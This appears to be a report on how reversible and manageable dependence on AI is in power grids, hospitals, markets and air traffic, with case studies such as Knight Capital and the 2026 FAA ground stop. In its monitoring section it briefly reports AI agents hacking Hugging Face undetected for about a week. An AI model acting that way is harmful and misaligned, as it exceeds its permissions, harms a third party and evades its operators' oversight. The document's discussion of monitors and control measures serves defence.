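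Suppose a utility can keep its manual forecasting method as a fallback at a cost of 3 (say, in millions of dollars). If the AI proves unreliable, switching away from it costs 5 with the fallback and 60 without it. Let p be the chance that the AI proves unreliable. The expected costs are

with the fallback: 3 + 5p

without the fallback: 60p

Keeping the fallback is cheaper when 3 + 5p is less than 60p, which means that p is above 3/55, or about 5.5%.

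| Chance that the AI proves unreliable | Expected cost with fallback | Expected cost without |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| 5.5% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 12.0 |

The table shows that the fallback is worth buying even for a manager who thinks the AI is 90% likely to be reliable. If the fallback costs 3 every year, however, the 5.5% figure must refer to the chance of trouble in any one year, and a long record of good performance may eventually justify dropping the fallback.

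The calculation also assumes that the fallback works when the utility needs it. If there is only a 50% chance that it does, it saves half as much on average, and the break-even point rises to 10.9%. But the utility may be counting only its own losses. Suppose an unreliable AI without a fallback would cost customers another 240. The break-even point for society as a whole is then 3/295, or about 1%. The best argument for letting a regulator decide is that a utility that put the chance of the AI being unreliable at 3% would save money by dropping the fallback, at its customers' expense.

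Some losses don't fit into a table like this. In a 2006 article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguished two kinds of irreversibility. One, used by economists, is a commitment that people can't recover, for which option value is the right tool. The other is the loss of something that money can't replace, such as a human life or a species. Sunstein thought regulators should pay extra to avoid irreversible harm while they wait for better information, but not an unlimited amount. Because everything is irreversible in a strict sense, even an afternoon spent playing tennis, the harm also has to be serious.

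Sunstein also warned that precautions can themselves cause irreversible losses. For example, a hospital that refused to use AI in colonoscopies to protect its doctors' skills might miss some adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not. It is much less certain that finding more adenomas prevents many cancers, and the American Gastroenterological Association has declined to recommend for or against the technology.

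### Whether people lose the skills they hand over

The fallback is often a person, so it is more likely to work if people keep a skill they rarely use. Colonoscopy is a useful example because doctors perform it both with and without AI, and hospitals measure the results.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

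Patients were not randomly assigned to the earlier or later period, so something else may have changed. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but they were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Even after adjusting for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period. Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that workload could explain the result, because the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors would miss more adenomas even if they had lost no skill.

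*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that the number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds because the number did fall from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, which is close to the relative fall in the main measure. The fall missed statistical significance because the counts varied so much between patients. The number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, did not fall at all, but they were so rare that the data cannot rule out a drop of almost half.

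A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
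| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher odds. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, so their figures are weak evidence. The trial would also have missed any decline in finding polyps smaller than 5 millimetres.

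Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, and the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once people work unaided again. That would be good news for a hospital that wants to give up AI over several months, but less reassuring for a control room that loses its AI without warning, because staff there would be in much the same position as the Polish doctors on a day without it. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the AI, since it gave them no measurable help.

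Other medical evidence is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of clinical skill loss only in the Polish study. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI performed better afterwards, but it included only six doctors.

Randomised experiments give clearer results on shorter and simpler tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then took it away without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and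 AI had helped some weaker participants pass that check. When they fixed this in a second experiment with 585 people, the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%).

Participants who mostly asked the assistant for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them could explain the gap. They also lost nothing by skipping a problem, unlike an operator in a blackout.

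The experiment probably measured missed practice and reduced effort, since 15 minutes with an assistant is hardly enough time to forget fractions. The same applies to a trial that Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes, in which 52 software engineers did a coding task and then took a quiz on it. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on average, and the others 67%. These results matter most for new staff, who may never learn to do the job without help.

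The closest parallel to infrastructure is a 2018 study, also reported in Scientific American, of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is a single case, but it covers the length of time a utility would depend on a forecasting model.

People are also poor judges of how well they would manage without AI. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants who had used AI in one round of a game rated their later, unassisted play more highly than the control group did, but they didn't reliably play better. Those who did best with AI tended to do worse without it (correlation −0.31). *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that predictions based on people's AI-assisted results on logic puzzles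 overestimated how well they did once the AI was removed. Good results with AI and confident staff are therefore not evidence that the manual fallback works.

### Restarting systems that need each other

A service may be hard to restart even with skilled staff and undamaged equipment. Most large thermal power stations need outside electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. After a complete blackout, operators begin with the few power stations that can start alone, usually hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with a battery or diesel generator. They use these to supply the next stations, and reconnect customers in small blocks to keep supply and demand in balance. Engineers call this a black start. Quebec is well suited to it because most of its electricity is hydroelectric.

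Each step of the restart requires the control room to communicate with power stations, substations and crews. The telecommunications network needs electricity too, and its batteries usually last for hours rather than days. Suppose the batteries at the main exchanges last eight hours and the restart plan restores power there in seven. If a fault delays the plan by two hours, the batteries run out, crews have to drive between sites to pass on instructions, and the restart may take days instead of nine hours.

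The model of two interdependent networks from Buldyrev and colleagues can illustrate how sharp this threshold might be. Imagine that engineers have repaired every node but nothing is running yet. A node can start if it has a link to a running node in its own network and its partner has one in the other network. Let s be the share of partner pairs that can start by themselves because they have their own power. The share that ends up running, S, is the smallest solution of

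S = s + (1 − s)(1 − e^(−kS))²

With an average of four links per node (k = 4), if 1.8% of pairs can start by themselves, the restart stalls with only 3.3% running. If 1.9% can, it spreads to about 96%. These percentages don't apply to an actual grid, where operators follow planned routes, but they show how a few dead batteries could determine whether a network restarts slowly or not at all, even if nothing else is damaged.

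AI can add circular dependencies to a restart. If operators need a cloud-based tool to plan the restart, they cannot plan it until the data centre has power. The tool may also require staff to log in through a service that is down. Load forecasts are least reliable at this point, because many forecasting models use recent demand as an input, and recent demand has been zero. In cold houses, every heater comes on at once when the power returns, so demand can be well above what is normal for the weather. Operators need a paper restart plan that works without the AI, and they need to practise it before an outage.

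### How an organisation can stay able to leave

Dependence on AI isn't inevitable. Zhou's hospital tried a colonoscopy AI for three months, found no significant improvement and stopped using it. The trial was short, the doctors could still work without the tool, and somebody had measured whether it helped. Most infrastructure operators could arrange the same conditions at the start, though maintaining them for ten years takes more effort.

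Practice is the obvious way to keep skills. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice for clinicians. If the AI is better than the clinicians, patients treated on those days may get worse care. A utility can avoid this problem by having staff prepare a manual forecast alongside the AI's and using only the better one. That doesn't work for AI that adjusts equipment within seconds, because no person could take over. The fallback for those systems has to be an older automatic controller or a safe fixed setting.

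Drills also have to reach enough people. If a control room has 12 operators and drills two of them every three months, each operator gets a turn once every 18 months. None of the studies above measured how quickly control-room skills fade, so a utility would have to test its own staff to find out whether that is often enough.

Leaving a supplier requires data as well as people. A new forecasting model must be trained on years of demand and weather data, so the utility should keep its own copy in a format that other software can read. It should also log the old model's inputs and outputs so that it can compare a replacement with the old model on the same days. With an AI agent, more of the value may lie in its instructions, permissions and connections to other software. These are harder to move, and a contract that promises "data export" may not cover any of them.

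Being able to replace a supplier helps an organisation end its dependence on one company, but not on AI. If rival models share a flaw, the organisation needs staff who can work without them or an older method, and competition between suppliers preserves neither. For most utilities, whether dependence on AI can be reversed therefore depends on keeping those staff, even though staff are the easiest cost to cut.

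### What to ask for

A verdict on whether a particular system is reversible needs figures that somebody has measured. An assessor should ask for these:

| Measurement | What to check |
|---|---|
| Longest restoration time in a test, with the date | Whether the test assumed that phones, cloud services and logins would work |
| Expected harm after one hour, one day and three days | How much of it money or later work could repair |
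| Date and length of the last manual run | Whether staff had warning, and how their errors compared with the AI's |
| Number of staff who did a manual run in the past year | Whether they could cover every shift, including nights and holidays |
| Time and cost to replace the supplier | Whether anyone has loaded the exported data into another system |
| Hours of battery or fuel at each essential site | Whether they outlast the time it takes to restore what the site depends on |

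Each result needs an expiry date, because a change of staff, supplier or software can invalidate it. An estimate can't replace a test, particularly for the manual run, because people who work with AI tend to overrate how well they would do without it. If nobody at the utility knows when staff last ran the forecast by hand, the assessor should set the cost of switching at 60 rather than 5.

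## Judging whether operators can contain a failure in time

A manual fallback that takes an hour to start is little help if a failure does its damage in ten minutes. The third test, manageability, is therefore a race. Operators manage a failure only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to contain < time until the failure is severe

The clock starts when the failure begins, which may be long before anyone notices it.

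Suppose a faulty update has reached one system, and the number of affected systems doubles every 10 minutes. A team that needs 30 minutes to respond faces 8 affected systems. A team that needs 90 minutes faces 512, so it takes three times as long and has 64 times as much to repair. If the operator could just about cope with 100 affected systems, the time available is

10 × log₂(100) ≈ 66 minutes

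The first team succeeds and the second fails. If the number of affected systems doubled every five minutes instead, the operator would have only 33 minutes. Extra capacity doesn't help much against this kind of growth. At the original rate, an operator that could cope with 1,000 affected systems, ten times as many, would gain only 33 minutes.

Average response times are misleading for the same reason. If a team takes 30 minutes to respond 19 times out of 20 and 90 minutes the other time, an average of 33 systems are affected, and the one slow response accounts for more than three-quarters of the total. An assessor should therefore ask how long the response takes under difficult conditions, such as at three in the morning on a public holiday.

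Good data on these times are rare. The best come from trading, where exchanges record when each order arrives and investigators can reconstruct a failure second by second.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a software error at the American broker Knight Capital sent unwanted orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes. It cost the firm more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The software was ordinary automation, not AI, but the firm faced the same problem as operators of AI systems, who must stop a system that acts faster than people do. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalised the firm.

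| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using an order-routing function called Power Peg but leaves the code on its servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the part of the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and doesn't retest it |
| Late July 2012 | A technician fails to copy new software to one of eight servers, and nobody checks |
| 1 August, from 8:01 | An internal system sends staff 97 e-mails that mention a Power Peg error |
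| 9:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server begins sending orders without stopping |
| Next 45 minutes | Staff look for the cause while the system keeps trading |

The eighth server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. The trading also affected other investors, because the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

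The e-mails began 89 minutes before the market opened, so Knight had almost twice as long to prevent the failure as the failure lasted. But the firm had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

### Six means of control

To contain a failure, operators can use monitoring, limits on what the AI may do, human override, rollback, isolation and fallback. Much of the current official advice on these measures is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with eight partner agencies on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and hospital ventilation.

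Monitoring requires a record of what the AI receives and produces, a definition of safe behaviour, and someone who will act on an alarm. CISA recommends that operators also list every AI component and everything that relies on it. The most common weakness is too many alarms. A monitor that checks an AI system every five minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks will produce about 1,050 false alarms a year. If the system has four serious faults a year and the monitor catches them all, only about one alarm in 260 is real, and staff will soon stop responding quickly.

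A monitor that has failed completely raises no alerts, just as if nothing were wrong, so operators may first learn of a problem from someone outside. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were behind the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, though OpenAI says the account contains inaccuracies. An assessor can test a monitor by feeding it a fake fault without warning and timing the response.

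Limits on what the AI may do take effect without anyone having to notice a problem. Engineers must decide beforehand which actions are acceptable and enforce the limits in separate software, so that an error in the AI can't remove them. Limits often fail because they apply to single actions when the danger is in the total. Knight capped the price of most orders, but it had no automatic cap on what the whole firm could buy and sell. A utility that lets an AI change demand by at most 50 megawatts per command has the same gap, since a hundred such commands could add up to 5,000 megawatts. Operators can recognize this failure when a series of permitted actions leads to a result nobody would have approved.

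The strictest limit is to give the AI no control. CISA prefers designs that send data out of the control network for the AI to analyse, without giving the AI permanent access to that network. It also says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

To override a failing system, a person needs a way to stop it, and must also see the problem, understand it, and have permission to act. When the market opened, senior staff at Knight could see large positions building up, but their main monitoring screen didn't show the limits for each account, fell behind when trading was heavy, and couldn't stop orders. The SEC also found that technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Override may be failing if people are still looking for the cause while the system is running. A written rule that lets the shift supervisor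 stop the AI without asking anyone, and investigate afterwards, could remove most of the time spent deciding.

When the AI only makes recommendations, staff approving every one is a warning sign. The assessor can include a few bad recommendations in a training exercise and count how many of them the staff approve.

Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, requires a copy of that version, evidence that it still works, and confidence that the new version caused the problem. Knight's staff wrongly guessed that the new software was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This left the old Power Peg code to handle orders there too, and the flood of orders grew. The immediate worsening was a sign of the mistake, and trying the rollback on one server first would have revealed it with much smaller losses. When AI runs on a supplier's computers, the earlier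 version may no longer exist, so the contract should specify how long the supplier will keep it.

Isolation cuts the faulty system off from everything else. For Knight, it would have stopped the orders at once, though the firm would still have had to sell the shares it had already bought. Isolation requires a complete list of connections, including any that a supplier uses for remote maintenance, or the trouble keeps spreading after the disconnection. Disconnecting the AI also stops any equipment that needs its signal to run. CISA advises operators to ask suppliers whether a product can work without constant internet access, and to keep the ability to switch off its AI features.

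The fallback that keeps a service going after its AI stops has to start quickly enough and handle enough work. Suppose a hospital's AI sorts 60 scans an hour by urgency, while its staff can sort 40. If the AI fails, the backlog grows by 20 scans an hour. After six hours it is 120 scans, and an urgent scan at the back of the queue waits three hours before anyone looks at it. The fallback started on time but can't keep up, which a short drill might not reveal. CISA recommends setting thresholds for returning to older automation or manual control, so that operators don't have to decide during an emergency when to switch.

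### Flash crashes and circuit breakers

Failures are more dangerous when many firms' systems react to one another, because no single firm can stop them. On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company set the program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other traders passed the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

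In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used trading records and the official account to reconstruct the crash. The contract's price fell 5.1% in about 13 minutes, and buy orders shrank to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4% within 23 minutes. The researchers concluded that high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, had not caused the crash but had made it worse.

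Five seconds is too short for a group of people to confer and make a decision. The pause probably helped by interrupting the automatic selling and giving buyers a chance to return, although a single recovery isn't enough to prove that. The pause also protected only one market. Between 2:40 and 3:00 that afternoon, while the futures contract was recovering, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Exchanges later cancelled these trades.

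The United States already had market-wide circuit breakers, but none took effect that day because the overall market did not fall far enough, according to the official report as quoted by Benzinga. Exchanges had mostly set their own rules for individual shares. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, said in a statement reported by PBS that differences between those rules had made the disruption worse.

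Regulators and exchanges began a trial to align the rules across exchanges barely six weeks after the crash, according to Schapiro (2010) in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure*. Every exchange would halt trading in a large company's shares if their price moved 10% within five minutes. In 2012, regulators and exchanges also revised the market-wide rules. Trading now halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close, unless the fall happens late in the afternoon. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

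The market-wide rules were tested in March 2020, when fear of COVID-19 caused four halts in eight trading days. On 16 March the index crossed the 7% threshold one second after the market opened, too fast for a person to have made the decision to halt trading. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the mechanism had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. Representatives of the exchanges and large trading firms wrote that report, so they were judging a system they helped to run. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* is also favourable, but it is a press release from the exchanges' trade body, the World Federation of Exchanges.

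On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt, by as much as five percentage points on 16 March. The halts gave traders time to think, as intended, but did nothing about the pandemic that was driving prices down. Similarly, when an operator pauses a faulty AI system, the pause is useful only if someone uses it to find out what is wrong.

### What carries over to power and health

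Trading can usually be stopped safely, an advantage that other infrastructure lacks. Investors can wait 15 minutes to sell a share, and exchanges can cancel trades that went badly wrong. A grid operator can't halt electricity for 15 minutes, because the halt would itself be a blackout for customers, and a black start (restarting the grid after a total shutdown) takes far longer than that.

Grids also have automatic protection. Relays disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second, and if supply falls far short of demand, other equipment cuts off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Like a circuit breaker on an exchange, this protection acts on a measurement that engineers chose beforehand, and it works whether the cause is a storm, a broken generator or an AI system. But it limits the total harm by shifting it onto the customers who are cut off, who may lose their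 heating in January.

The exchanges' practice of testing together carries over well to utilities. The exchanges' working group recommended that important trading firms take part in at least one circuit-breaker test every year and confirm that they can receive a halt message and resume trading afterwards. A later New York Stock Exchange rule filing, published by the SEC, commits the exchange to join every industry-wide test and to help report on any halt within six months. Utilities that share an AI supplier could run a similar drill by switching off the supplier's service for all of them at once, since separate drills would not show whether they all planned to buy the same spare electricity.

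A hospital can switch off a prediction tool in seconds, but it may take much longer to notice that the tool is failing. When Epic's sepsis tool missed a patient, no alarm sounded, and the patient's condition might have worsened for reasons unrelated to the tool. A hospital could discover a pattern of missed cases only by comparing the tool's predictions with what later happened to many patients, which takes weeks or months. Fast circuit breakers would help little here because they need a measurement that changes quickly when something goes wrong. A hospital would do better to check a sample of the tool's results against a clinician's judgement every day.

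### What operators have to do

CISA's guidance is voluntary, and its disclaimer states that it imposes no requirements. The American Hospital Association (2025) told its members that the guidance could help them with energy control, ventilation and life-safety systems, which may bring it to more people's attention.

Most binding rules concern the service rather than the AI. Grid operators in North America must meet reliability standards whatever software they use. American brokers must have controls that prevent erroneous orders and keep the firm within preset financial limits. The EU's AI Act addresses AI directly. It requires high-risk systems, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water, to be designed so that people can override or stop them. Technical standards are less developed than these rules. CISA notes that international AI standards are mostly written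 for office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure requires.

Knight's case shows the danger of relying on binding rules alone. The rule on brokers' controls had applied to the firm since 2011. Compliance staff had listed Knight's existing controls, confirmed that they worked, and concluded that the firm complied. They hadn't asked what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. The chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012, five months before the failure, and believed it was accurate. The SEC could punish the firm only after it had lost the money.

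An assessor who sees a certificate should ask for evidence that operators can contain a failure in time. Useful evidence would be a dated record of an unannounced exercise in which staff had to stop the AI, with separate times for detecting the failure, deciding to act and containing it.

### Where control breaks down

Some AI systems act too quickly for people to supervise each action. If a system makes one change every second, it will make 1,800 changes in the 30 minutes operators take to respond. CISA advises caution with AI that directly controls equipment because problems can escalate before operators notice them. A second AI could monitor the first at the same speed, but if the two models share a flaw, the second may approve the first one's mistakes. A simple fixed rule, such as a voltage limit, is often a better check because it is unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

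Shutting the system down can also do harm, which makes people hesitate. Suppose a real failure will cost $50 million unless operators stop the AI in time. If a shutdown costs $2 million, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of a real failure is above 4%. If the shutdown itself causes an outage costing $30 million, the chance has to be above 60%. Operators facing that higher threshold will reasonably wait for more evidence, which delays their decision. A utility can therefore speed up its response by making shutdowns cheaper, for example by keeping its fallback running alongside the AI.

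Safeguards can also set one another off. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* explains that on 24 August 2015, safeguards on the New York Stock Exchange kept nearly half of the shares held by exchange-traded funds from opening on time. Because a fund's value depends on the shares it holds, traders had trouble working out what the funds were worth. The funds' prices fell sharply, and other safeguards produced 1,278 trading halts, 1,058 of them in exchange-traded products. The delayed openings can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung wildly even though those shares had opened on time. Still, an operator with several automatic safeguards should test what happens when they all act at once.

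There may be nobody with the authority to coordinate a response across sectors. Even within finance, coordination took years. In the United States, futures and shares have different regulators. In March 2020, overnight futures trading still hit its limit after a 5% fall, while share trading halted after a 7% fall. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange raised its overnight limit to 7% that October, more than ten years after the 2010 flash crash.

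Containing a failure is harder when it affects several sectors. A cloud provider might discover a dangerous flaw in an AI service used by banks, hospitals and a power company. Shutting the service down at once would protect the banks but leave the hospitals with a backlog. The banking regulator can speak for the banks and the health ministry for the hospitals, but neither can weigh the two against each other. The government might have the power to decide in an emergency, but officials would first have to understand how each sector uses the service. Until then the provider decides alone, probably according to its contracts. An assessor should find out who would make this decision and whether that person has ever practised it, because there is no limit on how long the decision could take if nobody knows who would make it.

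### When resilience is enough

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience, which could address much of this. If essential functions can continue through a shock, operators don't have to predict every failure or stop each one in time. A hospital's generator is useful whether a storm, a software update or an AI agent caused the outage.

Knight's failure supports the reply. In October 2011, the firm lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks kept using test data after a drill. It fixed that problem without asking what else could send bad orders. A cap on the whole firm's trading would have applied to both failures, although nobody had foreseen the later one. In the later failure, Knight built up unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or almost $150 million a minute on average. At that rate, an automatic cap of $300 million would have stopped the orders in about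 two minutes, before anyone knew about the missing server. The firm already had automatic cut-offs for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

This kind of protection still has to act before the failure spreads, but it detects the harm directly, so no one has to find the cause first. It works if the harm can be measured while it is still small, and if it is safe to stop or to continue at a reduced level. It also has to keep working despite whatever caused the failure. Shared reserves, for example, may not be enough if every utility makes the same bad forecast.

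Resilience is much weaker against harm that is permanent from the start. A hospital may be able to keep treating patients after an AI agent publishes their records, but the records are still public. Resilience is also weak against failures that keep doubling, since even a tenfold reserve may add only half an hour. And some failures outlast the reserves. If the power comes back before a hospital's generator runs out of fuel, it hardly matters whether anyone understood the failure, but in a three-day outage the hospital needs someone who can find the cause and fix it.

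## Testing the claim against large infrastructure failures

Five large failures since 2024 show how the three tests work in practice: the CrowdStrike software update and the loss of data-centre load in Virginia (both July 2024), the Iberian blackout of April 2025, the Amazon cloud outage of October 2025, and the American flight stoppage of November 2026. Investigators have not traced any of them to an AI system, so they are mainly evidence about what happens when essential services depend on one another. They are also a biased sample, because all five became well known for being large or strange. They can show how such failures unfold, but not how often an ordinary fault grows into one.

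### The American flight stoppage of November 2026

On the afternoon of 13 November 2026, air traffic controllers across the United States began losing radar and radio signals intermittently. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped all departures nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The trouble started at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable. The job needed a new router, a device that directs data through a network. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, described what happened to a House subcommittee on 1 December, as reported in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*:

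1. On 21 October a technician tried to install the router, failed, and suspended the work.
2. On 13 November he came back and had trouble again. The main fibre line had a fault that he didn't know about, and it kept the router from configuring itself properly.
3. He forced the installation through.
4. This set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line, which spread through the network to the control centres.

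*New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. That is only 200 to 250 a second, but it was more than the FAA's older equipment could handle. Seventeen of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights became unstable. A similar router in Texas, which had been running for a few weeks, also malfunctioned. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites.

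When one facility has a problem, the FAA normally hands its planes to a neighbouring one. Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA accident investigator, explained in WFTV's *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter* that this was impossible on 13 November because the fault had hit both the primary and backup systems across the whole network.

The companies and officials involved disagree about who was to blame. L3Harris says that two types of router were incompatible. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December that the router was sound and that L3Harris had configured and placed it so that messages kept circulating, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. Cisco, which made the older routers, found in an internal review that L3Harris had put routers with a certain broadcasting feature at the edge of the network, when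 they belong at its centre, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, a reprint from The Wall Street Journal. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose subsidiary Juniper made the new router, says the device did what the installer had configured it to do.

All of them have something to lose, and Duffy was also asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise the system. But their accounts of the mechanism are compatible, since in each a new router sent more messages than old equipment could absorb. L3Harris said it had asked "the router manufacturer" for a software change, while Hewlett Packard Enterprise said nobody had asked it for one. Both statements can be true if, as the Journal's sources say, the request went to Cisco.

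The FAA's analysis of the root cause is still preliminary. On 2 December Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and to audit the FAA's oversight of it. He also accused the company of withholding network logs from the day of the failure, which it denies.

### Why the figures for the flight stoppage differ

Reports of the stoppage's length range from "about four hours" to four and a half hours (WPXI, 2026). Both are fair because they use different starting times. IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday* says the instability began at 3:36 p.m. Eastern Time, the FAA stopped departures at about 3:54, and flights resumed at 8:15. By that timeline, the stop lasted about 4 hours and 21 minutes, and the whole disruption about 4 hours and 39 minutes.

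The cancellation figures are harder to reconcile. The flight-tracking company FlightAware had counted 9,132 cancellations for Friday by early Saturday, while the FAA later put the number at about 12,462. The FAA warned that the stop did not directly cause all of these. That must be right, because the analytics firm Cirium estimated that only about 11,000 flights were due to leave American airports after 4 p.m. The FAA's total therefore has to include flights from earlier in the day or from abroad.

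Airlines cancelled more than 6,600 flights on Saturday and just over 1,300 on Sunday, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What to know about flights after the U.S. nationwide ground stop* (2026). That brings the three-day total to about 17,000 using FlightAware's figure for Friday, or about 20,400 using the FAA's. Travel Noire (2026) cites a Reuters total of "over 18,000", which lies between the two. Some of those flights would have been cancelled without the stop, since airlines had been cancelling 3.4% of U.S. departures before it, or roughly 900 on a day with 26,000 flights.

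Cirium estimated that 1.5 million people had booked seats on the 11,000 evening departures. This is the most misleading number, because some reports describe it as the number of people affected. It includes some people who flew late that night and leaves out everyone whose flight was cancelled on Saturday.

### How the stoppage does on the three tests

Several people had foreseen this type of failure. Scripps News' *In its rush to upgrade air traffic control* reports that in September 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that the FAA's rushed upgrade risked "excessive disruptions". A similar failure had delayed 820 flights in 2009, after a technician from Harris, which later became part of L3Harris, set up a router incorrectly while installing fibre.

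Nobody seems to have foreseen that a change in Arkansas would lead to trouble in Texas and then everywhere else. "We didn't think that should or would happen," Duffy said. The precedent was also a poor guide to the scale of the failure, since its 820 delays were a small fraction of what followed in 2026.

The FAA had some reason for confidence. Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reports that technicians had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without problems. But 68 successes are consistent with a failure rate of about 4.3%, which would mean about 155 failures among the more than 3,600 routers the FAA plans to convert. The 68 sites also may not have had a damaged fibre line. The failed attempt on 21 October, 23 days before the flood, was better evidence about El Dorado than all 68 successes.

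The stoppage does better on manageability, at least at first. *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the FAA halted departures about 18 minutes after the instability began, without knowing the cause, and that about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. A plane at the gate can wait safely, as a share sale can during a trading halt.

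Finding the fault took hours. An FAA employee eventually helped to locate the site in Arkansas. According to Cisco's review, L3Harris prolonged the disruption by detecting the instability late. Slow detection was one of the main complaints, as it had been after the 2009 outage seventeen years earlier. The FAA found then that a system meant to warn engineers about overloaded routers had failed.

The disruption to service was almost completely reversible. By Monday, airlines were cancelling only 73 of 25,586 flights, according to Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop*. But passengers could not get the weekend back, and a refund does not undo missing a funeral.

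AI seems to have played no part. Three days before the stop, the FAA had extended an AI planning tool called SMART to the airspace of all 22 centres. The tool analyses weather, schedules and other data at an office near Washington, and staff there send recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which passes them to controllers. WTVF's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* reports that government officials and the tool's developer, Air Space Intelligence, said it had nothing to do with the failure. Both have an interest in saying so, but the later testimony supports them. The router alone explains the flood, and the trouble in El Dorado began before SMART went nationwide.

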